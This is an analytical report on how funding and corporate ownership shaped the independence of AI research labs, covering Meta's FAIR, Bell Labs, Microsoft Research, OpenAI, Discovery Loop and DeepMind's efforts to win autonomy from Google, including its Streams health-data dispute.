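LeCun stopped directing the lab in 2018 and became Meta's chief AI scientist. In June 2022 Meta broke up its central AI organisation. The teams working on recommendations, ads and commerce moved into product engineering, and FAIR moved into the research arm of Reality Labs. Meta (2022) promised that FAIR would keep its mission of making fundamental breakthroughs through "research excellence, open science, and broad collaboration". The move separated FAIR from the teams whose work most directly increased advertising revenue. This protected its scientists from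 short-term product demands but made their value to the company harder to see.

Language models soon became much more important to Meta. In February 2023, 14 researchers published a paper on Llama, Meta's first major language model. More than half of them had left the company within six months (Fortune, 2025). Meta assigned later Llama models to a separate product group called GenAI. In April 2025 Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University who had directed FAIR since 2023, announced that she was leaving and did not name a successor (Fortune, 2025). A former employee told Fortune that FAIR had been "dying a slow death". LeCun disagreed and called it a new beginning. In May 2025 Rob Fergus, one of the lab's early leaders, returned from DeepMind to run it.

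In June 2025 Meta made a large investment in the data company Scale AI and, as part of the deal, hired its head, Alexandr Wang. Wang took charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which included FAIR. LeCun, who had reported to the chief product officer, Chris Cox, now reported to Wang, according to Storyboard18.

A memo that August changed FAIR's role to an "innovation engine" whose ideas would go into the large models that Wang's group, TBD Lab, was training, according to *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* (2025). In October, Meta cut about 600 jobs in the division, across FAIR and the AI product and infrastructure teams, The Dallas Express reported. Some of FAIR's senior directors lost their jobs, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

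### Why LeCun left

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company, with Meta as a partner. He called FAIR's impact "spectacular" and its creation his proudest non-technical achievement, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*.

LeCun was much blunter in an interview with the Financial Times, which The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarises. He considers large language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), while Meta's new hires were fully committed to them. He wanted to work on models that learn from video and other data about the physical world. He complained that product teams had ignored FAIR's new ideas in favour of safe and proven ones. He described Wang as inexperienced in research and said that staying had become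 "politically difficult".

LeCun had reasons to present the story this way. He was starting a company that depends on the view that the rest of the industry is wrong, and Oreskovic (2026) reported in March that it had raised $1.03 billion from investors including the chip maker Nvidia. LeCun also said that the Llama 4 team had "fudged" the model's published test results "a little bit", and that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved. But by his own account he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he was probably repeating what colleagues had told him. He is a better witness on his own treatment, and there his account is milder than the headlines. According to VnExpress' *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’*, LeCun told the newspaper that Wang did not actively direct his work.

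### The case for reorganising and the case against

LeCun's complaint about the product teams also supports what Meta did, because if good ideas were sitting unused in the research lab, feeding them directly into the company's main models should waste fewer of them. Meta also had an urgent problem in 2025, because Llama 4 had disappointed and competitors were ahead. According to The Dallas Express, the October job cuts were part of an effort to streamline operations. The cuts also affected product and infrastructure staff, so Meta was not simply choosing products over science.

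Meta released the first model from Superintelligence Labs by April 2026. In October it launched Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called "our first frontier model" in the company's third-quarter results (Meta, 2026). More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up a personal assistant based on the Muse models in its first six weeks. These results are good evidence that the new division can build products quickly, but weaker evidence in favor of moving FAIR into it, because Meta also hired many researchers from rivals and doubled its capital expenditure over roughly the same period.

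Critics mainly worry about what Meta gave up. In *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2025) argued that Zuckerberg had stopped looking for the next big shift in AI and was chasing the latest trend. If language models turn out to have the limits that LeCun expects, Meta will have fewer people working on an alternative. Nelson's argument about broad companies also applies. Meta has only its apps and headsets, so it has less reason than Alphabet to pay for research with unpredictable results, even though its advertising business is growing faster.

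### From Llama to Muse

Meta released the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of its Llama models. Anyone with enough computing power could download, run and modify the models, subject to some conditions in Meta's licence. Meta kept its training data private, so outsiders could build on the models but could not repeat the training. Llama therefore passed part of the second test of research that serves science.

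Meta makes its money from advertising, so it could release its AI models at little cost. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2024 that selling access to AI models was not Meta's business model, so releasing them did not undercut its revenue. A company that depends on model subscriptions would be giving away its main product.

That reasoning is weaker for Muse. Meta offers it to the public as an assistant that people use mostly for shopping, and has named subscriptions and fees on purchases as possible sources of revenue. In July 2026 Zuckerberg also spoke of "entirely new enterprise opportunities" from AI. If Meta sells Muse, letting competitors download it for free would cost the company money. Zuckerberg had written in July 2025 that Meta would need to be careful about which models it released openly. Without the weights, people who use Muse as an assistant cannot examine or change the model as researchers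 did with Llama.

An AI lab may become less open as its work begins to pay for itself. While advertising covered the whole cost, Meta could give its models away to help its reputation and hiring. A model that earns its own money is better protected against a fall in advertising revenue, but the company has more reason to keep it secret.

### What FAIR lost without being bought

FAIR was a department of Meta with no legal independence or independent budget, so its freedom always depended on Meta's management. For years that management was generous, and FAIR looked more independent than many separate companies.

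Meta was not short of advertising money when it ended its generous funding of FAIR. It cut jobs at the lab in October 2025, the same month it reported a 26 percent rise in quarterly advertising revenue. Its total research and development spending also kept rising steeply. A company with secure profits can still stop funding open-ended research and move the money to another of its labs.

FAIR's choice of research questions narrowed next. LeCun, one of the most famous scientists in the field, could still choose his own. For other researchers, the August 2025 memo defined FAIR's purpose as being useful to TBD Lab's models. They could still propose projects with no connection to language models, but would have had a harder time arguing for the computers to run them.

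The evidence on publishing is less clear. LeCun suspected that some people at Meta, perhaps including Wang, wanted him to stop saying in public that language models were a dead end, but he kept saying it. Meta tolerated this dissent from its chief scientist, but FAIR's other staff may not have been able to publish as freely as before. Their findings were now meant for models that Meta hoped to sell, so the company had a commercial reason to hold back papers. It had no such reason with PyTorch, for example.

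FAIR had little say over how Meta used its results at any stage. Its scientists could not make product teams adopt their ideas.

A lab can therefore lose much of its independence without being acquired, although a buyer may change a lab faster or further than its original owner would. FAIR's history suggests that a lab built inside a company starts with less bargaining power. The founders of an independent lab can refuse to sell, or demand written promises about budgets and publishing before they sign. FAIR's scientists had no such opportunity, and their main leverage was the threat to leave. By the end of 2025, many of them had left, including the lab's founding director.

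## Research labs paid for without advertising

Meta earns almost all its money from advertising, so FAIR's history cannot show whether advertising money weakened the lab or whether any corporate owner would have. Labs with other sources of funding help to separate these explanations. A telephone monopoly paid for Bell Labs, and software and cloud computing pay for Microsoft's research. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was first funded by donations, then by investors and paying customers, and began selling advertisements in 2026. Discovery Loop, founded in August 2026 by four of Google's best-known researchers and engineers, is funded by investors, including Google.

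### Bell Labs and the telephone monopoly

AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, set up Bell Labs in 1925. By the mid-1950s its operating companies controlled 98 percent of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85 percent of its local facilities. They bought all their equipment from AT&T's own manufacturer, Western Electric, which relied on Bell Labs for its technology. The operating companies also paid AT&T a fee based on their revenue, and AT&T used part of it for basic research.

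Regulators limited AT&T's profit to a fair return on its investment, which made research cheap for its shareholders. Suppose a telephone company has $1,000 million of equipment, running costs of $300 million and an allowed return of 7 percent. It may collect $370 million from callers. If it then spends $10 million on research and the regulator accepts the expense, it may collect $380 million, and its profit is still $70 million. The callers pay for the research, and they can't switch to another telephone company.

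With this money Bell Labs could work on almost anything. Its first head of research listed chemistry, magnetism, optics, physiology and even meteorology among its fields, because nobody knew which science would help with telephones. Its scientists invented the transistor, the solar cell and the laser. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that by 1956, about 58 percent of the patents of the Bell System, AT&T's group of companies, had their main use outside telecommunications. A government investigation in 1934 found that Bell used only 4,225 of the 9,255 patents it owned or controlled.

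### What happened when others could use Bell's patents

In 1949 the US government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The Defense Department depended on Bell Labs for military research and lobbied to keep the companies together. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. It also had to license its 7,820 existing patents for free to nearly anyone who asked, after years of charging royalties of 1 to 6 percent of the sales price.

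Watzinger and colleagues used the decree to measure how much Bell's patents had held back other inventors. A new patent must cite the older patents it builds on, even if the licence is free, so citations from other companies roughly measure how much those companies used Bell's inventions. The economists took 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit, which Bell could not have chosen with the decree in mind. They compared these with 70,180 patents that were published in the same years, were in the same technical classes and had received the same number of citations by 1949.

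Until 1954, Bell's patents and the comparison patents received almost the same number of citations. Bell's patents pulled ahead in 1955, when other companies could already expect compulsory licensing, and kept their lead until about 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired. The decree added 0.020 citations a year to the roughly 0.115 that each Bell patent would otherwise have received from other companies, a rise of 17 percent. Young, small companies and individual inventors cited Bell's patents 32 percent more, and everyone else 6 percent more. Four large companies that already had access to the patents through their own agreements with Bell did not cite them more often, so a general surge of interest in Bell's fields probably does not explain the rise.

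The decree did not increase follow-on inventions in telecommunications equipment, the industry it was meant to open up, where AT&T's operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other manufacturers' telephones. In the journal version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) again found a lasting increase only outside telecommunications. Google's competitors may face a similar obstacle. Judge Mehta gave some of them access to Google's search data, but the data is of limited use if they cannot reach users, and Google can still pay to be the default search engine.

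The 1956 consent decree narrowed Bell's research without cutting its budget. The lab's staff grew from 10,000 in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965, but a growing share of the Bell System's patents concerned telecommunications, the only business AT&T could now enter.

### Basic research after the 1984 break-up

AT&T gave up its local telephone companies on 1 January 1984 to settle a second antitrust case. It kept Bell Labs and Western Electric but lost the local companies' fees, which had supported basic research. It also now faced competition in long-distance calls and equipment.

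Basic research continued for a time. In 1985 Steven Chu and colleagues at Bell Labs used lasers to cool atoms almost to absolute zero, work that later won Chu a share of a Nobel Prize. Around 1990 the lab's management tied research more closely to AT&T's businesses. In 1996 AT&T turned its equipment business into a separate company, Lucent, which took most of Bell Labs with it. Lucent shrank when the telecommunications boom collapsed, and merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. Two years later the merged company withdrew from basic physics.

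The break-up of AT&T removed Bell Labs' steady income and left it much more exposed to a bad year in the equipment market. The cuts came over more than twenty years, and the deepest followed a market crash. Other large American companies also cut back on science in those decades, so the break-up cannot be the whole explanation.

### Microsoft's two ways of paying for research

Microsoft makes most of its money from software and cloud computing. In the year to June 2025, it had an operating profit of $128.5 billion on revenue of $281.7 billion and spent $32.5 billion on research and development. Search and news advertising brought in about $13.9 billion, or 5 percent of its revenue.

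Microsoft Research, founded in 1991, has published its work much as a university department would. In 2015 four of its researchers in Beijing described residual networks, in which shortcuts carry information past each layer of a neural network. These shortcuts made it possible to train networks with more than a hundred layers. Microsoft released the code and the trained models, and nearly every large language model, including those of Microsoft's competitors, now uses such shortcuts.

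In September 2014 Microsoft closed its research lab in Silicon Valley, cutting about 50 jobs as part of a much larger round of layoffs. One of the lab's scientists, Leslie Lamport, had just won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Microsoft was very profitable that year and could easily have afforded to keep the lab, just as Meta could have afforded to keep the jobs it cut at FAIR.

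Microsoft has also paid for research at a company it doesn't own. It invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI spent much of the money on Microsoft's computing services. Microsoft's total commitment grew to about $13 billion over the following years. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft received a stake of about 27 percent and the right to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

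Microsoft's influence over OpenAI was tested in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and told Microsoft only minutes before the public announcement. Microsoft had no seat on the board and no power to reverse the decision. But it could offer jobs to Altman and the rest of the staff, and it already had the right to use OpenAI's technology and owned the computers the staff worked on. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Employees' loyalty to Altman and the value of their own shares also mattered, but the threat was credible because Microsoft could have put them back to work quickly.

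### OpenAI from donations to advertising

OpenAI, which no company has bought, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit lab whose founders announced $1 billion in pledges. They wrote that its research would be "free from financial obligations" and encouraged its scientists to publish.

OpenAI's donations, which came to less than $140 million, could not pay for the computers it needed. In 2019 the nonprofit created a company under its control that could take investors' money but limited their returns. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. The 2025 reorganisation removed the limit and turned the company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The nonprofit still appoints the board and held about 26 percent of the shares after the reorganisation.

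OpenAI also became less open. It described GPT-3, its 2020 language model, in a detailed paper, but sold access to the model instead of releasing it. When it launched GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered. Secrecy protects a product that customers pay for, but OpenAI had already warned in 2018, before it had such a product, that safety concerns would make it publish less. OpenAI partly reversed the trend in August 2025, when it released two models that anyone could download, though they were weaker than its best.

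OpenAI's revenue has grown quickly, but its costs have grown faster. Revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Citing the Financial Times, Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* that the company spent $34 billion in 2025. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) gives computing commitments of $750 billion through 2030, but Radar Digital is a small news site and its figures need confirmation.

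In May 2024 Altman called advertising "a last resort" for OpenAI, but the company began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August the ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), which presents them as a way to keep a free version available to more than a billion weekly users. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* (2026) reports that the number of advertisers grew from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 by October. In early December Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, said the annual rate had reached $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

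These rates project a full year's sales from a short period, and the latest period includes some of the year's busiest shopping days. Even a full year at $3 billion would have covered about 9 percent of what OpenAI spent in 2025. Alphabet takes in $3 billion of advertising revenue in less than four days. Advertising therefore does not sustain OpenAI's research at present, although it helps pay for free users and reduces the amount the company must raise from investors.

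A lab that belongs to an advertising company can be under less pressure to sell ads in its own products. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and then its chief executive, was asked whether the lab felt pressed to earn money from things such as ads. He said it felt no "immediate pressure" to make "knee-jerk decisions", according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). Hassabis had an obvious interest in drawing a contrast with OpenAI, and Google already shows ads alongside AI answers in its search engine. But his point fits the two companies' finances, since Google's existing businesses can cover a chatbot's costs for years, while OpenAI must regularly persuade new investors. Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told staff in August that the company would sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027,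 or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026).

### Discovery Loop and a supplier that is also an investor

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 after 27 years, on the day Google announced a change of leadership at DeepMind. He founded Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals to build AI that proposes experiments, runs them and learns from the results. The company is starting with machine-learning research, where it can be its own first customer (Jacobs and Dean 2026, on the website of one of its investors). It plans to move on to other sciences and engineering.

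Dean told the New York Times that the new company, Discovery Loop, might make decisions "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests". Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) took this to mean that leaving a public company gave Dean more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries, and Fortune (2026) read it similarly. The remark is weak evidence that Google had stood in his way, because it describes what Discovery Loop could do, and Dean named no project that Google had refused. He told Wired that the idea had come together only in recent weeks, according to GeekWire (2026). Sundar Pichai told staff that Dean wanted to try something new (Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, 2026).

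Like OpenAI's main company, Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation. This legally allows its directors to put a scientific goal ahead of some profit, but does not oblige them to in any particular case. Under the law of Delaware, where most large American start-ups register, only shareholders can sue directors who neglect the public purpose.

Pichai called Discovery Loop "independent" in the same message in which he named Google as its founding investor and cloud partner. Google will supply its computing power for at least the first year, GeekWire reports. In December the company announced that it had raised $1.2 billion in a round led by two venture capital firms, with Alphabet also investing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*, notes that the company did not disclose its valuation, but that Business Insider had reported talks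 at around $10 billion. At that price, all the investors in this round together would own little more than a tenth of the company, so Alphabet probably cannot outvote the founders.

A technology company that invests in a start-up could have more influence as its supplier than as a shareholder. Suppose a company called Lantern invests $200 million in a start-up that then pays $150 million to rent Lantern's computers. Lantern gets most of its money back as revenue and keeps its shares. When the rental contract ends, Lantern can raise the price or give the machines to other customers. Either could slow the start-up's research, and Lantern doesn't need a vote on the board to do either.

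How much this matters depends on how many computers the lab needs and how easily it can move. At a hypothetical price of $3 an hour per chip, running 10,000 chips would cost about $263 million a year, so $1.2 billion would last more than four years, and the lab could look for another supplier. With 50,000 chips, the money would run out in eleven months, and the lab would have to please whoever will fund it next.

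Dean (2026), in *Our Seed Round*, says that the company's 43 staff have built their own systems for storing files and scheduling work, giving them "complete control" over when and where experiments run. Such software could make it easier to move to another cloud, but the company would still need one, and moving would take longer if the team has written its programs for Google's own chips. OpenAI escaped reliance on one supplier by signing large contracts with several of Microsoft's competitors, but it owes those companies money whether or not its own revenue grows.

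Discovery Loop has had little time to publish anything. Dean writes that it has begun sharing early results with a small group of companies, which suggests it intends to sell at least some of its work. Alphabet will also collaborate with it on software for machine-learning research, so the start-up's independence does not cut Google off from its ideas.

### Which pressures come from advertising

A company in any business may cut research it can afford, as Microsoft did in 2014 and Meta did in 2025. Companies also steer the research they fund towards their own markets. At Bell, the share of patents in telecommunications grew, though this followed a court settlement that limited which markets AT&T could enter.

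Google has been reluctant to risk its search ads, but companies that don't depend on advertising also fear undercutting their old products. In the early 1930s a Bell Labs engineer, Clarence Hickman, built an answering machine that recorded on magnetic tape. AT&T kept it off the market because it feared that people would use the telephone less if their conversations could be recorded, as the legal scholar Tim Wu recounts in *The Master Switch* (2010).

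Labs tend to become more secretive when their research becomes the product. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's design while selling access to the model, and Bell charged for its patents until a court settlement stopped it. Advertising revenue reduced the pressure for secrecy at Meta while the company had no plans to sell Llama.

Advertising creates one conflict that other sources of money do not. When someone asks a chatbot which running shoes to buy, a company funded by subscriptions has a reason to give the most useful answer, but if a shoe company is paying it for ads, it also has a reason to mention that company's shoes. Advertising also rewards companies for holding people's attention, as it does at Meta. Before running its first ads, OpenAI promised that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Google has faced the same conflict in search for more than twenty years. The conflict mostly affects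 assistants, recommendations and search. It hardly affects projects such as predicting the shapes of proteins, which have no place for ads.

How secure a lab's funding is probably matters more than where it comes from. Bell Labs could study almost anything while its parent company, AT&T, had a monopoly on telephone service. OpenAI changed its legal form twice because it had no such secure income. Advertising has given Google similar security, but that income depends on search users, who are free to leave.

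## DeepMind's sale to Google and its attempts to gain independence, 2014 to 2021

Unlike FAIR's scientists, DeepMind's founders had a company to sell and could set conditions. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former video-game designer, started DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg, an AI researcher he had met at University College London, and Mustafa Suleyman, a friend since his schooldays. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. They sold the company to Google in January 2014 and then spent years trying to regain some control.

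The fullest account of that effort is Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, where Mallaby works. The book is therefore probably a better guide to what DeepMind's founders wanted than to what Google's managers thought.

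### Why the founders sold

DeepMind began with little money for its large aims. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019), an investigation for The Economist's sister magazine 1843, reports that the company raised £2 million, £1.4 million of it from the billionaire Peter Thiel. Competing for leading researchers costs far more. In 2017, under Google, DeepMind spent £200 million on staff alone.

Yet according to Hodson, DeepMind had plenty of cash when it sold, and Hassabis had sketched a plan to pay for the research by designing games. That plan was risky. Hassabis had closed his earlier games studio, Elixir, in 2005 after several of its games flopped, and even a successful studio would have struggled to earn hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

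Google could offer cash and computers immediately. *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) gave another reason for the sale: Google knew how to build products for billions of users and could bring DeepMind's discoveries to the public sooner.

Facebook also wanted to buy DeepMind. According to the New York Times' *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders a bigger payout than Google did but would not accept their conditions. If that is right, the founders gave up money to get promises about how a buyer would use their work.

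Google did not disclose what it paid for DeepMind. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), an AFP news report, cites estimates of $400 million to $500 million. Hodson gives $600 million, and the New York Times gives $650 million. Hodson also reports that Thiel and other early investors made a 5,000 percent return, or about 51 times their money.

### What Google agreed to

According to the New York Times, the founders demanded that any buyer not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI the lab built. Suleyman pushed hardest for the board, according to a LessWrong review of Mallaby's book. Both demands were about how the buyer used the lab's results, and neither would have stopped Google from cutting DeepMind's budget or replacing its managers.

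Hodson reports that DeepMind and Google also signed a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, in the year before the sale. It gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the lab might create it. A source close to both companies told Hodson that all three DeepMind founders sat on the panel. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement, and the claim that it had solid legal force comes from one anonymous person familiar with the deal.

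Even if the contract was as strong as that person believed, it covered only AGI. Google could use everything DeepMind made before AGI, including software that cut the cost of cooling Google's data centres. The parties might also have disagreed about whether a system counted as AGI, and Google would have had a strong commercial reason to argue that it did not.

The contract would also have been difficult to enforce. If Google had broken it, DeepMind would have had to sue its own parent, and Google could have replaced the directors who voted to sue. The threat of a lawsuit would have been more credible if someone outside the group, such as a charity, could also have sued.

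The ban on military use had a similar weakness, because it depended on Google continuing to honour it. Google later signed military contracts despite objections from some of DeepMind's staff.

### The safety board meeting at SpaceX

The safety board met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it. Google's leaders and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended. Musk came away believing that Google's leaders would not accept any limit on their power, according to an aide's recollection in Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023). Four months later Musk helped found OpenAI, which became DeepMind's main rival.

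The board was supposed to give outsiders a say over how Google used DeepMind's results. Its failure exposed a problem with choosing them. People who understand AI well enough to judge a leading lab's plans often have money or ambitions in the field, and board meetings show them what the lab is doing. People without such interests are easier to trust but may not know what to ask.

Hodson's 2019 article suggests that some form of ethics panel still existed on paper four years later. No public record shows it blocking or changing anything Google wanted to do.

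### Project Mario and the nine-member board

Mallaby told Axios that Hassabis was not always attached to the Google deal. In August 2015, the month of the SpaceX meeting, Google announced that it would become one of several companies under a new parent, Alphabet. The new structure made it easier to imagine DeepMind as a separate company still funded by Alphabet. DeepMind's plan to become one was code-named Project Mario.

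Mallaby describes a proposed board of nine people, with three from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three from outside both. A majority would need five votes, so either company would have to persuade at least two outsiders, or the other company, to win a vote. This would have given DeepMind a share of legal control and some influence over its budget and the use of its results. The choice of outsiders would have been the most important decision about the board.

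The make-up of the nine-member board would not have protected DeepMind by itself. Under British company law, shareholders can dismiss directors by a simple majority vote. A company can protect a rule in its articles, the document that governs how it runs, so that an ordinary vote cannot change it, but the shareholders can still change the rule if they all agree. Google was DeepMind's only shareholder, so it could have agreed to the board and later abolished it.

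A lasting arrangement would have needed another shareholder, such as an independent trust holding one special share with the right to veto changes to the board. DeepMind could not create that share without Google's consent. Legal independence therefore required Google to give up a power permanently, which is much harder for a company to accept than a promise about how it will use that power.

Larry Page, Google's co-founder and Alphabet's chief executive at the time, was sympathetic to DeepMind's attempt to gain independence. In 2016 he and DeepMind's founders got as far as a term sheet, a short document that lists the main points of a deal before lawyers write the full contract. Term sheets usually do not bind either side to complete the deal, and English courts generally won't enforce an agreement to keep negotiating. Page was willing to discuss separation, but the term sheet did not transfer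 any power to DeepMind.

### Finding money outside Google

A separate DeepMind would still have needed money for staff and computers. Hoffman pledged $1 billion, according to Mallaby. The pledge would have strengthened DeepMind's financial independence, and it gave the founders a more believable alternative if Google refused their terms.

But the $1 billion pledge would have covered less than three years of losses at the 2017 rate, when DeepMind lost £282 million and $1 billion was worth roughly £770 million. By 2019 the annual loss had reached £477 million, or about $660 million, and the same pledge would have covered about a year and a half. If DeepMind had left on bad terms, it would probably also have lost its income from other Alphabet companies, which was £54 million in 2017, and the money would have run out sooner.

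Hoffman's money could not have bought DeepMind either, unless Google had agreed to sell. The founders could have used it to leave and start a new lab, but Google would have kept the code, the trained models and the contracts of everyone who stayed.

DeepMind also tried to earn its own money. Mallaby describes a secret team that worked on financial trading. Trading seemed to suit a lab with excellent mathematicians and no consumer products, because a good trading model can make money without customers.

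Trading needs capital, though. To cover DeepMind's 2017 loss of £282 million with an excellent return of 20 percent a year after costs, the team would have needed about £1.4 billion, nearly twice Hoffman's pledge. A bad year could also have wiped out the research budget. DeepMind closed the team before it could make the lab self-supporting.

A profitable trading team would not by itself have made DeepMind independent. Google owned the whole company, so it could have taken the profits or cut its payments to DeepMind by the same amount. The team might have made DeepMind cheaper to own, which would have helped in negotiations, but it could not have secured the lab's budget while Google kept legal control.

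### The global interest company

DeepMind's leaders told staff in June 2017 that the lab would become a "global interest company", which, as the name suggests, would have duties to the world as well as to its financial backers. The founders suggested, among other things, a legal structure like a nonprofit's, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021), The Verge's summary of an investigation by Parmy Olson for the Wall Street Journal. They argued that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build.

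Many British charities are companies limited by guarantee. Such a company has no shares, only members who promise to pay a small sum if it fails. Nobody can buy it, and no investor can demand that it put profit first. This structure would have protected DeepMind's legal control of itself and its say over how others used its results.

Becoming a company without shares would have made DeepMind's budget harder to protect. DeepMind could not have sold shares to investors or given them to staff, and it was competing for researchers with companies that paid partly in valuable shares. It would have had to rely on donations, loans or a long contract with Google. Donations later proved too small for OpenAI, and DeepMind could have run into the same problem within a few years.

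Google replied with a marked-up version of DeepMind's proposal, which kept the talks open but left Google free to reject the next draft. The announcement to staff had made the founders' position harder, because they had promised their employees something only Google could deliver.

### How one promise fared

DeepMind's health work shows what happened to a public promise when the lab's owner wanted something different. In July 2015, doctors from the Royal Free, a group of hospitals in London's National Health Service (NHS), approached DeepMind about building software. This led to Streams, a phone app that alerted doctors and nurses to acute kidney injury, sudden kidney damage that often has no early symptoms. Streams did not use AI, and its alerts came from a standard NHS formula for blood tests.

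DeepMind began receiving patients' records in November 2015. Powles and Hodson (2017), in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, found that the records covered every admission, discharge and transfer over more than five years and included many people who had never had a kidney test. DeepMind announced the project in February 2016 without mentioning the scale of the data, which a *New Scientist* investigation revealed that April.

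DeepMind assured the public that the data would "never be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". But the first contract, eight pages long, was between the Royal Free and Google UK Limited. It had no terms for keeping the records separate from Google's other data, and it allowed the company to build tools for many illnesses besides kidney injury. Powles and Hodson concluded that the assurance had almost no legal basis, although they saw no reason to doubt that DeepMind meant it. The parties replaced the contract with a much more detailed one in November 2016.

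Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, ruled in July 2017 that the Royal Free had broken the law when it supplied DeepMind with the records of about 1.6 million patients. The regulator criticised the trust, which was legally responsible for the data (*Royal Free*, 2017). In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) admitted that DeepMind had treated Streams as a tool for doctors and paid too little attention to patients and the public, writing, "We got that wrong." The same week, a spokeswoman repeated that DeepMind would never link the data to Google's products or commercialise it in any way, according to Digital Health News' *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception*.

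DeepMind had also invited nine outsiders to review its health work. They did not have to sign confidentiality agreements and could hire their own experts at DeepMind's expense, but they had no power to stop a decision. One of them, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was more about appearances than real oversight, according to people who spoke to Hodson. When he asked for powers like those of a company's non-executive directors, they said, Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, argued that the panel was more radical than Bracken had expected because its members were free to speak publicly.

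The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) then asked whether Alphabet could order the health team to do something it had promised not to do, and whether a new chief executive could end commitments that went beyond what the law required. It recommended that DeepMind find ways to make its public promises reliable even after a change of leadership or a decision by its owners, and it urged DeepMind Health to entrench its separation from Alphabet.

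King (2018) replied for the company that month in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*. King pointed out that DeepMind's contracts allowed it to use patient data only on the hospitals' instructions, and promised to make these legal limits clearer. The reply did not take up the proposal to entrench the health team's separation from Alphabet.

Five months later, on 13 November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google. Hodson found through freedom of information requests that DeepMind's partner hospitals had received three days' notice. DeepMind told Hodson that "at this stage" none of the contracts had moved and that none would without the hospitals' consent. It also said that Google could not use the patient data for other products just because Streams had become a Google service. Computer Weekly reported that DeepMind promised to keep the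 data "strictly separate" from other Google projects.

The transfer took another ten months because each hospital group had to sign a new contract. ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division* reports that five signed. The sixth, Yeovil District Hospital, decided that it did not need Streams. In April 2019, Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* repeated a Wall Street Journal report that Google was dissolving the review panel, which had no contract of its own. Some panel members had questioned their access to information and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google.

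Whether DeepMind broke its promise depends on which part of it one means. There is no public evidence that Google combined the records with users' accounts or used them for advertising. The regulator had no outstanding concerns about the data in Streams by July 2019, according to Royal Free London. But Streams became a Google service, which made the data part of a Google product. Suleyman had also told the public that DeepMind operated autonomously from Google, which was no longer true for this project.

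The legal limits on the data survived because the hospitals could enforce them or refuse to sign, but DeepMind's separation from Google was a promise that nobody outside the group could enforce. The panel had identified this weakness before the transfer, and DeepMind could have reduced it by writing the separation into its contracts with hospitals. The contracts could, for example, have let a hospital cancel without penalty and have its data deleted if control of Streams passed to another Alphabet company.

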